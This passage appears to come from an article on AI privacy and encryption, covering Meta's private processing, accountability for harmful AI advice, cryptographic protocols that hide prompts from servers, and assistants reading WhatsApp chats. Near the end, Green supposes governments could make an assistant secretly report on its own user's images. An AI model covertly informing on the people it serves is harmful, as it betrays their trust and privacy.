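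Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by eWeek, worries about a lack of accountability for what the AI tells people. A company could partly address this by letting users report bad conversations, much as message franking lets a recipient report a message. This would help someone who had received dangerous medical advice, but it wouldn't reveal users who asked for dangerous help and got it, since they would have no reason to report the conversation.

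The privacy promise also has weaknesses. Barczentewicz notes that Meta's hardware does not yet encrypt data passing between the graphics processors, and that outside researchers still lack some of the access they need to check the system. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Matthew Green calls a similar system from Apple "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption", because it relies on complicated hardware and software instead of mathematics.

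Researchers are also working on mathematical ways to hide prompts from the servers that process them. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a protocol that lets a user have a server run an open model without revealing the prompt, and check the result. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up another approach, which splits the prompt between two servers that must not collude. With methods like these, a provider might control little more than which models it offers and who may use them.

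AI assistants may also begin to read people's encrypted chats. Meta plans a feature that will help users with any WhatsApp conversation, based on what has been said in it. Knodel and colleagues consider such processing compatible with end-to-end encryption only under strict conditions, including that the content is used only for that user's own requests. Green doubts that governments will let assistants serve only their users. They could demand that the assistant report whether its user has any illegal images, and a capable assistant could do so without a separate scanner. In his view, it would matter who was allowed to query the model, but not whether it ran on the phone or on trusted hardware.
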